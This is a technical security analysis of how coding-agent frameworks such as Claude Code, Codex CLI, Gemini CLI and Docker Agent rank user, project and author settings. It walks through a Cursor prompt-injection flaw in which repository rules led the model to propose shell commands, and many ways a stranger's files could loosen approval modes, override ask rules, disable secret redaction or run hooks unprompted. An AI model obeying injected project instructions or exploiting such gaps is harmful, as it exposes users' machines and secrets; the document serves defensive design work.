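An attacker could combine the override with prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. A malicious repository could include such text in its project rules, which are instructions for the model. The configuration file allowed shell commands and the injected text led the model to propose them, so the attacker could run code on the user's machine.

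The injected instructions and the permissive configuration would each have been less dangerous alone. If the user's settings had required approval for shell commands and stayed in force, the injected instructions would have led to an approval prompt that the user could refuse. Without the injected instructions, the permissive configuration would still have removed the prompt, but the model would have been less likely to propose anything harmful. Cursor's users needed their settings to stay in force because they could not rely on the model to ignore the instructions.

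The high score reflects how little an attacker needed. MITRE's entry rates the attack as low in complexity and as requiring no existing access to the user's machine, with a high impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's data and system. The attack did require the user to act, but only in ordinary ways. According to JFrog's *Cursor CLI Untrusted Project RCE* (2025), the most likely case was a user cloning a malicious repository and then running any query inside it. In an assessment attached to the CVE entry on the day it appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack.

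Cursor fixed the flaw in a patch, but as of 3 October no release version included it. If the patch's name starts with a date, Cursor built it on 17 September, nine days before the CVE number was reserved. MITRE's advisory identifies the affected software by Cursor editor version, while JFrog's lists Cursor CLI builds earlier than the patch, so the build number is the more useful check for command-line users. JFrog lists no way to reduce the risk other than installing the patch.

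The evidence consists of advisories, and JFrog published no demonstration. JFrog's description closely matches MITRE's, and *CVE-2025-61592* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats MITRE's text, so the three are effectively one account. That account establishes the fault and the fixed build, but not which global settings a project could override or whether Cursor fixed the problem by changing the order of sources, barring particular settings or adding a trust step.

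### Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also put the project first

OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, two other command-line coding agents, both document that a project's settings file overrides the user's, so this order is not in itself a fault by their standards. However, both require the user to trust the project before its settings apply.

| Framework | Which saved mode wins? | Can the author's mode switch off all prompts? |
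|---|---|---|
| Docker Agent | the user's | yes, if the user has set no mode |
| Claude Code | the project's, with exceptions | no |
| Codex CLI | the project's, once trusted | yes, as documented |
| Gemini CLI | the project's, if its settings load | no |

OpenAI's *Config basics* lists Codex's configuration sources from highest to lowest precedence: command-line flags, project files, profile files, the user's configuration, the system's configuration, and built-in defaults. If the user marks a project as untrusted, Codex skips the project's configuration files but still loads the user's. In a trusted project, it reads every configuration file from the project's root down to the current directory, and the closest one takes precedence. A file in a subfolder can therefore override the one at the root, and trusting the project covers both files.

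The `approval_policy` setting controls Codex's approval mode. With `on-request`, Codex can pause for approval, and with `never` it runs without approval prompts. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists the settings that Codex ignores in a project's file, which mainly concern model providers, credentials and telemetry. The list includes neither `approval_policy` nor `sandbox_mode`, which limits what commands can reach. According to this documentation, a trusted project can therefore replace the user's `on-request` with `never`, unless the user overrides it on the command line or an organisation's policy forbids it. This makes the decision to trust a folder matter much more in Codex than a user might expect.

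A profile is a named set of the user's own settings, which the user selects with a flag such as `--profile deep-review`. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Config basics* ranked profiles above project files, but the current version ranks them below. A trusted project's file can therefore now override a cautious approval policy that a user keeps in a profile, even if the user types the same command as before. The flag only selects a file, so the values inside rank as file settings. To override a project's setting, the user has to pass the value directly with `--config`.

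Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* lists seven layers of settings, from weakest to strongest: built-in defaults, system defaults, the user's file, the project's file, the system settings file, environment variables and command-line arguments. An administrator can therefore set a value in the system settings file that neither the user's file nor the project's can override. Environment variables override all of these files, and Gemini CLI can load them from `.env` files, including the project's own when the folder is trusted. The project's author may then have a stronger source than the project's settings file for any setting that an environment variable controls.

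Google limits the damage by restricting which modes any settings file can choose. The saved approval mode can be `default`, which prompts for approval, `auto_edit`, which approves file edits automatically, or `plan`, which is read-only. Only a command-line flag can turn on the mode that approves everything, the equivalent of Docker Agent's autonomous mode. A project's file can still loosen the user's mode, for instance from `plan` to `auto_edit`. The restriction also covers the user's own file, so anyone who wants to work without prompts has to pass the flag every time they start the program. This inconveniences some people, but it also prevents a forgotten line in their own settings from turning that mode on.

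Gemini CLI's trust condition is stricter than Codex's in one respect. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings in an untrusted folder and also prompts before every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic approval everywhere. None of the other precedence orders described here tightens the user's own setting based on the folder.

Google's documentation contradicts itself on whether new users get this protection. *Trusted Folders* describes the feature as disabled by default, while the configuration reference lists its setting, `security.folderTrust.enabled`, as true by default. If the feature is off, the project's file takes precedence over the user's without a prompt. Users can avoid relying on either page by setting the value to true in their personal file before opening an unfamiliar repository.

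## Settings that an untrusted file may not change

Claude Code ranks a repository's shared settings above the user's personal file, so ranking alone can't stop a stranger's repository from changing safety settings. Claude Code therefore uses scoped precedence, in which each key (a named setting such as `model`) has a list of sources that may set it. It ignores values from any other source. Anthropic's *settings reference* lists the permitted sources for each key. Many keys can go in any settings file, some only in sources that the user or the organisation controls, and a few only in managed settings.

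### Filter first, then rank

```
resolve(key):
    candidates = all (source, value) pairs that set this key
    remove each pair whose source may not set that value
    if no pairs remain:
        return the built-in default
    return the value from the highest-ranked remaining source
```

The second step checks the value as well as the source, because some keys accept only certain values from a repository.

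The framework has to filter out values from sources that aren't permitted to set them before it ranks the rest. Suppose a user has saved `plan` mode, in which Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan. A repository's file sets `bypassPermissions`, which runs everything without asking. Filtering first removes the repository's value and leaves `plan`. If the framework ranked first, it would pick the repository's value, reject it because of its source, and fall back to the built-in default, cancelling the user's plan mode.

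Anthropic describes the safe order explicitly for one key, `modelPicker`, which controls which models appear in the selection menu and under what names. Claude Code ignores this key in project files so that a cloned repository can't relabel the menu, then uses the highest-ranked value among managed settings, the command line and the user's personal file. For the approval mode, Anthropic says only that the barred values don't take effect from a project's files. This is consistent with discarding those values before applying precedence, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the user's own lower-ranked value then takes effect.

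### Three ways to restrict a key

| Rule | Example in Claude Code | What a repository's file can do |
|---|---|---|
| ignore the whole key | `autoMode` | nothing |
| ignore only the permissive values | `permissions.defaultMode` | set any other value, even over the user's |
| accept the strict value from any file | `disableClaudeAiConnectors` | tighten the user's setting but not loosen it |

In Claude Code's auto mode, a background classifier checks actions such as shell commands, so the user sees few prompts. The `autoMode` key contains plain-language rules for what the classifier should block and allow, for example which of a company's domains to trust. Claude Code doesn't read this key from either of a project's settings files. Anthropic explains that a repository or a build step could otherwise add its own allow rules.

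Ignoring only the allow rules would not be enough, because a list in `autoMode` can replace the classifier's built-in rules unless it includes the entry `$defaults`. A stranger could supply a list of things to block, leave out that entry, and remove more protection than the list adds. The rules are also written in prose, so a program can't reliably tell which of two is stricter. Barring the whole key avoids both problems, but prevents a team from sharing a useful restriction, such as a rule against `terraform apply`, which changes live infrastructure. Each member has to add that rule personally, or the organisation has to deploy it.

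Claude Code ignores only two approval modes, `auto` and `bypassPermissions`, when a project's files set them. Those files can still set the other modes, including `acceptEdits`, which runs file edits and common commands such as `mkdir` and `mv` without asking. The following results assume that the user starts Claude Code in a terminal, passes no flags and has no local file.

| User's personal file | Repository's shared file | Resulting mode |
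|---|---|---|
| `plan` | `bypassPermissions` | `plan`, if Claude Code filters first |
| `plan` | `acceptEdits` | **`acceptEdits`** |
| `default` | `dontAsk` | `dontAsk`, which denies calls that would otherwise prompt |

The second row is a downgrade. Claude Code's rule removes the worst values a stranger could choose, but it lacks the no-downgrade property because a remaining value can be more permissive than the user's own. A user who wants plan mode in an unfamiliar repository can pass `--permission-mode plan`.

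The VS Code extension is stricter. For conversations it starts, Claude Code reads the approval mode only from the user's file, managed settings and command-line settings. A repository can therefore turn on `acceptEdits` in a terminal but not in the extension. Anthropic evidently finds it practical to ignore any approval mode a repository sets in one interface, and doing the same in the terminal would prevent a repository from turning on `acceptEdits` there too.

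The key `disableClaudeAiConnectors` turns off the MCP servers that Claude Code fetches from the user's claude.ai account. It follows a tighten-only merge, so the connectors stay off if any settings file sets it to `true`, and a project's `false` can't override a `true` from the user or the organisation. The owner of a repository with confidential code can therefore switch the connectors off for everyone who works there.

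Keys with more than two values can work the same way if the values can be ranked by strictness. The `crossSessionInbound` key controls messages from the user's other Claude Code sessions, and its values are `accept`, `hold` and `refuse`, from loosest to strictest. A project's value applies only if it is stricter than the one from the user's or organisation's settings. If neither the user nor the organisation has set a value, a project's `hold` or `refuse` applies.

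Anthropic lets some keys take only a restrictive value. For example, `disableBypassPermissionsMode` accepts only `"disable"`, so any file can rule out bypass mode, and no other file can set a value that permits it again.

Strict values are harder to undo when any file can set them. A user can normally use the project's local file to override a team's setting, but for these restrictions a `false` there does not override a `true` in another file. To remove a restriction, the user has to find every file that sets it.

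A strict value also protects the user only if no other key can undo it. `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` stops Claude Code's file tools from reading outside the user's working directories, and it takes effect if any settings file sets it to `true`. But a separate key adds working directories, so a repository's settings could otherwise bypass the block by adding the user's entire home directory. Claude Code prevents this by not counting directories that only the repository's settings add.

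### Bypass mode before version 2.1.257

Before Claude Code version 2.1.257, any settings file, including a repository's, could turn on `bypassPermissions`, the mode that runs everything without asking. In `auto` mode, a classifier checks actions. An earlier edition of Anthropic's settings page shows that Claude Code had ignored `auto` in project and local files since version 2.1.142, so that a repository couldn't grant itself that mode. Between those versions, a repository's owner could therefore turn on `bypassPermissions` but not `auto`.

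Claude Code did show a confirmation dialog before a session entered bypass mode, and a repository's shared file could not suppress the dialog. This may be why Anthropic restricted `auto` first, although it gives no reason.

Once a user accepts the dialog, Claude Code saves `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt: true` in the personal file and stops showing it, so someone who had used bypass mode for one disposable project would have lost the warning for every later project. On an older version, a stranger's repository could apparently then start Claude Code in bypass mode without that dialog, though the separate prompt to trust the folder might still appear. This is inferred from the documentation and was not tested. The user's deny rules would still have helped, because Claude Code enforces them in every mode.

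### The local file has an uncertain owner

The restriction on `auto` and `bypassPermissions` also covers `.claude/settings.local.json`, which normally belongs to the user but which a stranger can commit to a repository. Anthropic treats the file differently from key to key:

| Setting | Does Claude Code accept it from the local file? |
|---|---|
| `auto` and `bypassPermissions` modes | no |
| `autoMode` rules | no, since version 2.1.207 |
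| skipping the bypass dialog | yes, except in background sessions |
| extra working directories, while the read block is on | only if git reports the file as untracked |

Checking whether git tracks the local file detects a copy that came with the clone, but not a change made later by a program, such as the build steps Anthropic is concerned about. Ignoring the local file helps when a build step is confined to the project's folder, because the step can't alter the user's personal file. It does little when the build step has full access to the machine and could alter both files.

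The restriction also inconveniences users who want auto mode in only one project. They can't save that choice for the project, so they have to pass a flag every time or turn the mode on for all projects. The second option is easier but riskier. Anthropic could avoid this by storing the user's choices for each project outside the repository. According to Anthropic, Claude Code already keeps some information about each project, such as trust decisions, in `~/.claude.json` in the home directory.

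### Docker Agent lets authors turn off secret redaction

An agent's author can set `redact_secrets: false` to turn off Docker Agent's default redaction of passwords and access keys. If a tool then reads a file that contains an access key, the key can enter the conversation and reach the company that runs the model.

An author may need to turn redaction off. For example, an agent that replaces expired access keys has to handle the full keys. However, the secrets belong to the user, who may not know that the author has turned it off.

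Docker is much stricter about the size of tool output. When a result from a tool such as the shell or an MCP server exceeds 2,000 lines or 50 KiB, Docker Agent saves the full result to a temporary file and gives the model a notice with an excerpt. Docker says this limit is always active and can't be removed through configuration. In the algorithm above, the key has no permitted sources, so the built-in value always applies.

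A fixed rule suits the size limit because the full result is normally still available in the file. It would suit redaction less well, because the agent that replaces access keys could never work. Docker could instead ignore `false` in an agent's file, so that only the user could turn redaction off. The agent's author would then have to ask users to change the setting.

Users may be able to restore the protection themselves, because redaction is a built-in hook. Hooks in the user's personal file run for every agent in addition to the agent's own hooks, and an individual agent can't suppress them. A user can attach the redaction hook to the three events where Docker Agent normally runs it:

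```yaml
# ~/.config/cagent/config.yaml
settings:
  hooks:
    tool_input_transform:
      - matcher: "*"
        hooks:
          - type: builtin
            command: redact_secrets
    before_llm_call:
      - type: builtin
        command: redact_secrets
    tool_response_transform:
      - matcher: "*"
        hooks:
          - type: builtin
            command: redact_secrets
```

Under the documented rules, this hook should redact secrets even when an agent's file contains `redact_secrets: false`. It should not redact them twice when the agent leaves the default on, because Docker Agent runs identical hooks only once per event. Docker doesn't describe this use of the hook, so a user should test it with a fake key before relying on it.

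Even if it works, the protection is incomplete. An agent's own hooks run before the user's, so they could receive a tool's output while it still contains secrets. If a hook fails at any of these three events, Docker Agent by default issues a warning and continues. An agent that needs full access keys will stop working until the user removes their hook.

### Git and VS Code also restrict who may set a key

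A Git repository's own configuration file normally overrides the user's global one. But Git applies certain options only when they are set in what its manual calls protected configuration, which consists of system-wide settings, the user's global settings and settings passed on the command line.

One such option is `safe.directory`, which lists repositories the user is willing to use even though another account on the machine owns them. If Git read this option from the repository's own file, the owner of a malicious repository could mark it as safe. Another is `uploadpack.packObjectsHook`, which names a command for Git to run.

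Git's developers reason that someone who can change the user's global settings or command line can already do serious harm without Git, so ignoring those sources would add little protection. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to accept `auto` from the user's home directory but not from a project's local file.

VS Code restricts where each setting can be changed through a scope, which the developer assigns when defining the setting. Users can change a setting with `application` scope only in their user settings, and one with `machine` scope only in their user settings or those of a remote machine. A project can also set those with `window` or `resource` scope. Microsoft's guide for extension developers gives an installation path as an example of a `machine` setting, since the path on one computer may be wrong on another.

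In VS Code, extension developers choose the scope of each of their settings. If they don't declare one, VS Code uses `window`, which lets a project's file set the value. Git similarly accepts an option from the repository's file unless Git's developers have restricted that option.

### Every new key needs a classification

Claude Code has well over a hundred keys, and any key whose sources its developers forget to restrict falls back to the general order. Anthropic's documentation records several restrictions that came in later versions:

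| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2.1.142 | Claude Code ignores `auto` mode from project and local files |
| 2.1.207 | it also ignores `autoMode` rules from the local file |
| 2.1.257 | it ignores `bypassPermissions` from project and local files |
| 2.1.285 | a user's ban on running commands outside the sandbox holds even if a project's file allows it |

These restrictions protect only people who have updated. If two colleagues clone the same repository, its file may start bypass mode for the one with the older version and have no effect for the other.

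Developers also have to classify new values of existing keys. Anthropic's documentation lists two approval modes that a project can't set. If the program checks against the same list, a new permissive mode would take effect from a repository until Anthropic added it. Listing the modes that a project *can* set would be safer, because Claude Code would then reject a new one until someone had considered it. Cloud sessions already do this and accept only four modes from this key.

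Classifying keys one at a time can also produce inconsistent results. The `dontAsk` mode and the newer key `denyInsteadOfPrompting` both deny calls that would otherwise prompt the user, but a repository's file can set only the mode. The inconsistency does little harm because neither setting approves anything the user would have refused, but a user is unlikely to guess which of the two an untrusted file can change.

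A safer design would accept a new key only from the user and the organisation until a developer explicitly allowed projects to set it. If the developer forgot to do this, the only consequence would be that a team's shared value didn't take effect, as with Docker Agent's user-first order.

The program could also require developers to classify every key before release. Docker does something similar for hooks, using a shared catalogue that records whether each event can block an action and what happens if a hook fails. Automated tests keep the documentation and the configuration format consistent with the catalogue. A similar catalogue of settings could record the permitted sources for each one. Tests would then catch a missing classification but wouldn't detect a bad one, so they would have passed if a developer had deliberately marked `bypassPermissions` as acceptable from any file.

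## How allow, ask and deny rules from several sources are merged

The approval mode has a single value, so a framework can settle a conflict by choosing one source. Permission rules come in lists, and entries from different sources can apply at once. For example, a user's list might forbid `sudo` while a project's list allows the test command. Frameworks therefore usually combine the lists, and how a command is handled then depends on the order in which the framework checks the combined rules.

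### One set of rules in Docker Agent

Docker Agent users write their own rules under `settings.permissions` in their personal file, and agent authors write theirs under `permissions` in the agent's file. According to Docker, the program merges both sets of rules at startup. It checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, and leaves any call that matches no rule to the approval mode.

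A user's deny rule overrides even a more specific allow rule. In Docker's example, the user denies every command that begins with `sudo`, an agent's file allows the exact command `sudo apt update`, and Docker Agent blocks it. Docker's *Tips & Best Practices* recommends personal deny rules for this reason and says that agent configurations cannot override them, but it does not say this about ask rules.

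### Three commands, with and without the author's file

Suppose a cautious user has this personal file:

```yaml
# ~/.config/cagent/config.yaml
settings:
  safety: strict
  permissions:
    ask:  ["shell:cmd=git push*"]
    deny: ["shell:cmd=sudo*"]
```

The user then runs a stranger's agent whose file contains one permission rule:

```yaml
permissions:
  allow: ["shell"]
```

| Command | User's file alone | With the author's file |
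|---|---|---|
| `ls` | ask (strict mode) | **allow** (author's rule) |
| `git push` | ask (user's ask rule) | **allow** (author's rule) |
| `sudo apt update` | deny (user's deny rule) | deny (user's deny rule) |

The author's rule names the whole shell tool, so it matches all three commands. Only the deny rule comes before it in the order. The other two changes are downgrades, and the user sees neither.

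This result follows from two facts that Docker states separately: in strict mode only an allow rule removes a prompt, and an ask rule does not override a matching allow rule. Docker advises anyone who wants a confirmation to narrow or remove the allow rule. That works for people who wrote both lists, but someone who runs an agent straight from a registry would first have to copy the agent and edit the copy.

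Docker's assurance that an author's defaults never outrank the user applies to the `safety` fields. An author who writes `allow: ["*"]` instead can get nearly the effect of autonomous mode, even if the user has chosen strict mode. Every call would run unless the user had denied it by name or had a stronger check in place.

All of this is an interpretation of the documentation and has not been tested. Docker's code documentation for version 1.23.5, from February 2026, gives the same order (deny, allow, then explicit ask), which supports the interpretation for `git push`. But it describes a package that is missing from the latest version of the program, and it covers how a finished set of rules is checked rather than how the rules are merged. Running a harmless agent with these two files and asking it to list a directory would settle the question.

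### Ask rules in files give way to the mode

An ask rule in a configuration file doesn't always trigger a prompt, even without an author's allow rule. Docker says that such rules prompt in strict mode and under the older default, but yield to balanced, restricted and autonomous modes, where they have no effect. In restricted mode, for instance, the call either runs or fails without a prompt.

Strict mode already asks about everything, and the older default asks about everything except read-only tools. So a file's ask rule seems to change the decision only for a read-only tool in a session where nobody has chosen a mode. In strict mode, the rule also stops hooks that approve calls from answering for the user. A user who works in balanced mode and adds an ask rule for reading files in a private folder would get no prompt, because reading a file counts as safe.

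Docker does this because it regards these rules as advice from the agent's author. That is sensible for rules an author wrote, because a user who has deliberately chosen autonomous mode shouldn't have to answer prompts that a stranger added. But Docker treats ask rules from the user's personal file the same way, even though they express the user's own wishes.

The documentation is also unclear about whether a mode the author chose overrides ask rules. One passage says that a mode the user has chosen overrides them, and another says that whichever mode is active does. If the second is right, an author's `safety: autonomous` overrides the saved ask rules of a user who has set no mode, even without an allow rule.

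By contrast, an ask rule added during a session always prompts, even in autonomous mode. The user can add one by picking "always ask" at a prompt, or a program can add one through Docker Agent's API. Taken literally, "always" includes calls that match an author's allow rule, though Docker doesn't discuss that case. The rule lasts only for the session, so the user has to add it again in the next one.

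Ask rules in files used to be stronger. In the February 2026 version, an explicit ask rule required confirmation even when the user had passed `--yolo`, according to Docker's code documentation. An earlier edition of Docker's permissions page also says that ask patterns from either source "force confirmation". Someone who wrote ask rules to work safely in autonomous mode may therefore have lost those prompts through an update, without changing their file.

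### The full order, and the guard that comes first

Permission rules are only the middle of the process. Docker gives nine steps for each tool call:

1. `tool_input_transform` hooks can rewrite the call's arguments.
2. `tool_guard` hooks check the rewritten call and can refuse it or require confirmation.
3. Older `pre_tool_use` hooks with the option `preempt_yolo` make a similar check.
4. A matching deny rule blocks the call.
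5. A matching allow rule approves it.
6. A matching ask rule prompts the user, subject to the mode.
7. If no rule has matched, the mode decides.
8. If the mode's decision is to ask, ordinary `pre_tool_use` hooks can allow or deny the call, or leave the question to the user.
9. If nothing has settled the matter, the user does.

The author's allow rule takes effect at step 5, so a user who wants to be sure of a prompt needs an earlier check. A deny rule takes effect at step 4, but it can only refuse. The `tool_guard` hook at step 2 can request confirmation, and Docker says that this request overrides an allow rule, `--yolo` and an earlier "always allow" from the same user. The guard belongs in the personal file because no agent can suppress hooks there.

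The user in the example could add this guard:

```yaml
# ~/.config/cagent/config.yaml
settings:
  hooks:
    tool_guard:
      - matcher: "shell|run_background_job"
        hooks:
          - type: command
            command: >-
              echo '{"hook_specific_output":
              {"hook_event_name": "tool_guard",
              "permission_decision": "ask"}}'
```

The hook returns "ask" for every command. Its matcher names two tools because Docker Agent can also run commands as background jobs. With the hook in place, the documented rules give ask for `ls` and `git push` and deny for `sudo`, as they did before the stranger's file arrived. Replacing the matcher with `*` would extend the hook to every tool, including tools that the file's author supplies.

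An author can also add guards, but they cannot cancel the user's. When several guards respond to one call, Docker Agent applies the strictest response, so for guards it does use a tighten-only merge. A guard's "allow" does not skip the later steps. If a guard crashes or takes too long, Docker Agent refuses the call.

The older `preempt_yolo` hooks are weaker in that a user's choice to "always allow this tool" during the session overrides the hook's request for confirmation. Docker recommends `tool_guard` for new checks.

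The guard overrides the user's own allow rules for shell commands as well as the author's, so a user who had allowed `ls` for convenience will get prompts for it again. If nobody is there to answer prompts, Docker Agent refuses every call for which a guard requires confirmation. A script that inspects each command could let the harmless ones through, but it would then depend on recognising commands by their text. Docker notes that its experimental WASM runtime, a version of the program compiled to WebAssembly, doesn't yet run these guards. Because this configuration is built from documentation, it is worth trying on a harmless command first.

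### Claude Code checks ask rules before allow rules

Claude Code also combines the permission lists from all its settings files, but Anthropic says it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific.

The next table shows the predicted, untested results of repeating the experiment with Claude Code in its default mode. The user has an ask rule for `git push` and a deny rule for `sudo`, and the repository's shared settings file allows the whole `Bash` tool, Claude Code's shell. The predictions assume that the user has already trusted the folder.

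| Command | User's file alone | With the repository's file |
|---|---|---|
| `ls` | allow | allow |
| `npm test` | ask | **allow** |
| `git push` | ask | ask |
| `sudo apt update` | deny | deny |

The user's ask rule for `git push` still applies, but the prompt for `npm test` disappears because it came from the mode, not from a rule. `ls` runs in both columns because Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands that need no approval.

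Claude Code partly closes the remaining gap by ignoring a repository's allow rules until the user trusts the folder, and the trust dialog lists those rules. The repository's deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only add restrictions. Claude Code also ignores any allow rule that is just `*`, though deny and ask rules may use that pattern. A repository can still allow all `Bash` commands, but it has to name the tool.

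Claude Code merges the lists but records which file each rule came from. A deny list can contain exceptions, which begin with an exclamation mark. If a user denies reading `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, a repository could try to override that rule with the exception `Read(!.env)`. According to Anthropic, an exception affects only rules from the same source, so the user's rule still applies.

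Checking ask before allow makes some useful configurations impossible. A user may want a prompt for every shell command except `npm test`. In Claude Code, an ask rule for `Bash` prompts for `npm test` too, even if another rule allows it. The same pair of rules would work in Docker Agent's strict mode, which checks allow before ask. Users can also run into this problem by accident. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting advice, someone who chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" may keep getting the same prompt, because the choice saves an allow rule and the project's shared file contains an ask rule.

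An ask rule that names the whole `Bash` tool is weaker than the order suggests. If the user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and kept its default options, sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt despite the rule. Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for that prompt. A narrower rule such as `Bash(git push *)` still prompts, so it is safer.

### AgentScope lets tools insist on a prompt

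AgentScope is a Python framework for building agents. Its *Permission System* puts deny rules first and ask rules second in every mode, including the one that otherwise skips permission checks. In the mode for unattended runs, an ask rule blocks the call because nobody can answer. Allow rules come much later, after the tool's own check.

The tool's check looks at the call's arguments and can return a request for confirmation that AgentScope calls "bypass-immune", meaning that an allow rule can't remove it. In AgentScope's example, a team allows a deployment tool for all targets because it is thinking of its test servers, but the tool's check still requires confirmation when the target's name begins with `prod-`. The built-in tools also request this kind of confirmation when a call would touch a sensitive path such as `.ssh/`, `.env`, `.bashrc` or the settings folders `.claude/` and `.vscode/`.

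This check protects people who forgot to write an ask rule, which neither Docker's order nor Anthropic's does. If Docker Agent had a similar check for `git push`, the stranger's allow rule would have had no effect. But AgentScope's `BYPASS` mode skips these prompts by design, so only deny rules, explicit ask rules and the tools' own refusals still apply.

The check is also only as trustworthy as whoever wrote the tool. It can return "allow" as well as "ask", and in the default mode "allow" approves the call before AgentScope evaluates any allow rule. A stranger's tool could therefore approve its own calls unless the user had a deny or ask rule for them. AgentScope's more recent description adds an earlier step that, in every mode, approves any call the tool reports as read-only. The user's deny and ask rules still come before that step.

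Every AgentScope rule has a `source` field, with values such as `userSettings` and `projectSettings`. The documented order does not use this field, so a project's allow rule counts as much as the user's. AgentScope could use the field to treat them differently.

### OpenClaw's layers can only remove tools

OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistant agents, passes the set of available tools through a series of filters. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* lists eight, including the global policy, the policy for a particular agent and the policy for sub-agents. Each filter can remove tools but can't restore one that an earlier filter removed.

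An allow rule in Docker Agent removes a prompt, while an allow list in OpenClaw limits the agent to the tools on the list. If OpenClaw's global policy permits reading and writing, and an agent's own list permits reading and running commands, the agent can only read. Adding a tool to the agent's list can't give the agent access to it unless the global policy also permits it.

If two lists have no tools in common, the agent has no tools left. OpenClaw then stops before it sends anything to the model, so the user learns of the conflict immediately instead of having to work out why the agent replies only with text.

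The guarantee doesn't cover profiles or sandbox settings. A profile is a ready-made set of tools that forms the first layer, and an agent's own profile replaces the global one. An agent's sandbox settings also override the global defaults, so one agent's entry can turn off a sandbox that the defaults turn on. In OpenClaw's examples, these entries are all in the same configuration, and its owner can reasonably make exceptions for particular agents. A framework that accepted such entries from strangers would need to apply the narrowing rule to profiles and sandboxes too.

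OpenClaw adds a separate approval step for commands that run on the real machine. Under *Exec approvals*, a command runs only if the policy, a list of permitted commands and, where it applies, the user all allow it. The stricter policy takes effect. An "elevated" setting of `full` skips these approvals.

### Three ways to repair the merge

Docker could fix the problem in the worked example by ranking the user's ask rules above the author's allow rules, showing the author's allow rules to the user for approval, or ignoring them.

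| Repair | `ls` | `git push` | `sudo` |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | allow | allow | deny |
| user's ask outranks author's allow | allow | ask | deny |
| user must approve author's allow rules | ask until approved | ask until approved | deny |
| ignore author's allow rules | ask | ask | deny |

The smallest change is to rank the user's ask rules above the author's allow rules. Freeact, Gradion AI's agent framework, checks ask rules before allow rules. Its documentation explains that this keeps a broad rule written for convenience from silently covering something the user always wants to confirm. Superagentic AI's *Policies & Safety* goes further for the coding agent SuperQode and lists a user's ask rule, alongside a hard deny, as something no layer can break. Docker could change its ranking and still allow exceptions, because the user's own allow rules could continue to override the user's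 ask rules. However, `ls` would still run without a prompt, because strict mode was the user's only protection there.

Having users approve the author's rules covers both commands and lets a team keep its shared list, but it works only if users read what they approve. A user may not realise that the single word `shell` in a list covers every command the agent can run.

Ignoring the author's allow rules is the safest fix and needs no attention from the user, but it has the biggest drawback for teams, who lose all their shared allow rules.

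The first two repairs work well together. If a user has approved the word `shell` without much thought, a personal ask rule should still produce a prompt before `git push`. The framework should ignore the author's rules when nobody is present to approve them, as in a scheduled run. Docker Agent would also need to stop a mode the author chose from overriding ask rules in the personal file.

All three repairs require the framework to keep track of who wrote each rule, and Docker Agent may not do so after the merge. It offers a hook that logs how it reached each decision. The values Docker lists for this log distinguish session rules from rules in files, but not the user's file from the author's. The log would show that an allow rule in a file approved `git push`, but not whether the user or the author wrote that rule.

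### What a text pattern misses

Even a deny rule that no author can override blocks only the commands it matches. Docker's recommended personal guardrails include a deny rule with the pattern `rm*-rf*`, which matches `rm -rf build` but not the equivalent `rm -r -f build`. Docker's claim there that "dangerous commands stay blocked regardless of which agent you run" is therefore too strong, and its warning that permissions are not a security boundary is the better guide.

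A rule also covers only the tool it names. The user's rule against `sudo` begins with `shell:`, so it doesn't apply to background jobs, which need a rule of their own.

Allow patterns can match more than intended. Docker's examples include `shell:cmd=ls*`, which is meant for listing files. The asterisk stands for any characters, so the pattern also matches `lsof`, a different program. Docker doesn't mention splitting a line that contains several commands before it applies the rules. If the line isn't split, the same pattern approves any line that starts with `ls`, including any other commands on it.

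Anthropic says that Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and requires approval for every part, while a deny or ask rule applies if it matches any one of them. Claude Code also ignores some prefixes, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. It doesn't treat a command as read-only if it can't fully parse it, and it always prompts the user for commands longer than 10,000 characters.

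Where a match is uncertain, Claude Code reads deny rules broadly and allow rules narrowly. An allow rule applies to a symbolic link (a file name that points to another file) only if it matches both the link and the file it points to, whereas a deny rule applies if it matches either one. A deny rule for `rm` still matches when the command first sets an environment variable, but an allow rule matches such a command only if the variable is one of a few that Anthropic considers safe.

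These precautions reduce the errors but do not eliminate them. Programs such as `devbox run` execute whatever command follows them, so an allow rule for `devbox run *` also approves `devbox run rm -rf .`. A rule that denies reading a file blocks Claude Code's file tools and the shell commands Claude Code recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends its sandbox for restrictions that must apply to every program.

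## Settings that run commands or redirect the agent's traffic

Approval modes and permission rules apply to tool calls. Some settings make the framework itself run a command or connect to a server without a tool call, so there is no approval step. For example, even if a user has chosen strict mode and denied every `rm` command in the shell tool, an author's hook can still delete files because the framework runs the hook directly.

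Four kinds of setting can run commands or redirect the agent's traffic: hooks, the commands that start MCP servers, scripts that fetch credentials, and environment variables, some of which hold the address of a service. The framework runs under the user's account, so the commands it starts can normally read the user's files and use the user's network connection. The table lists the rules Anthropic documents for these settings when they come from a repository in an interactive Claude Code session.

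| Setting | What the repository supplies | When it takes effect | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| hook | a command, web request or other action | at a set point in the session | the user trusts the folder |
| MCP server | a command that starts a program, or a web address | when Claude Code connects to the server | the user approves the server, or trusts a folder whose settings approve it |
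| credential helper | a command that prints a key or token | when Claude Code needs the credential | the user trusts the folder (stated only for `apiKeyHelper`) |
| environment variable | a value for Claude Code and the programs it starts | once the user trusts the folder, or at startup for variables classed as safe | trust, except for the safe variables; some variables never apply |

### Docker Agent runs the author's hooks alongside the user's

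In Docker Agent, the author's hooks and the user's hooks both run for each event, along with any hooks that other programs have installed in the user's configuration folder or that the user adds with command-line flags. The author can't suppress the user's hooks, but Docker describes no way for the user to suppress the author's.

A `session_start` hook fires when a session begins or resumes. Docker's documentation mentions no consent step before it, so a startup command set by the agent's author appears to run on the user's machine in every approval mode. The user's own hooks can't prevent this, because hooks on this event can't block anything and a `tool_guard` hook checks only tool calls. These claims are based only on the documentation, and running an agent whose startup hook writes a harmless file would test whether the command runs without consent.

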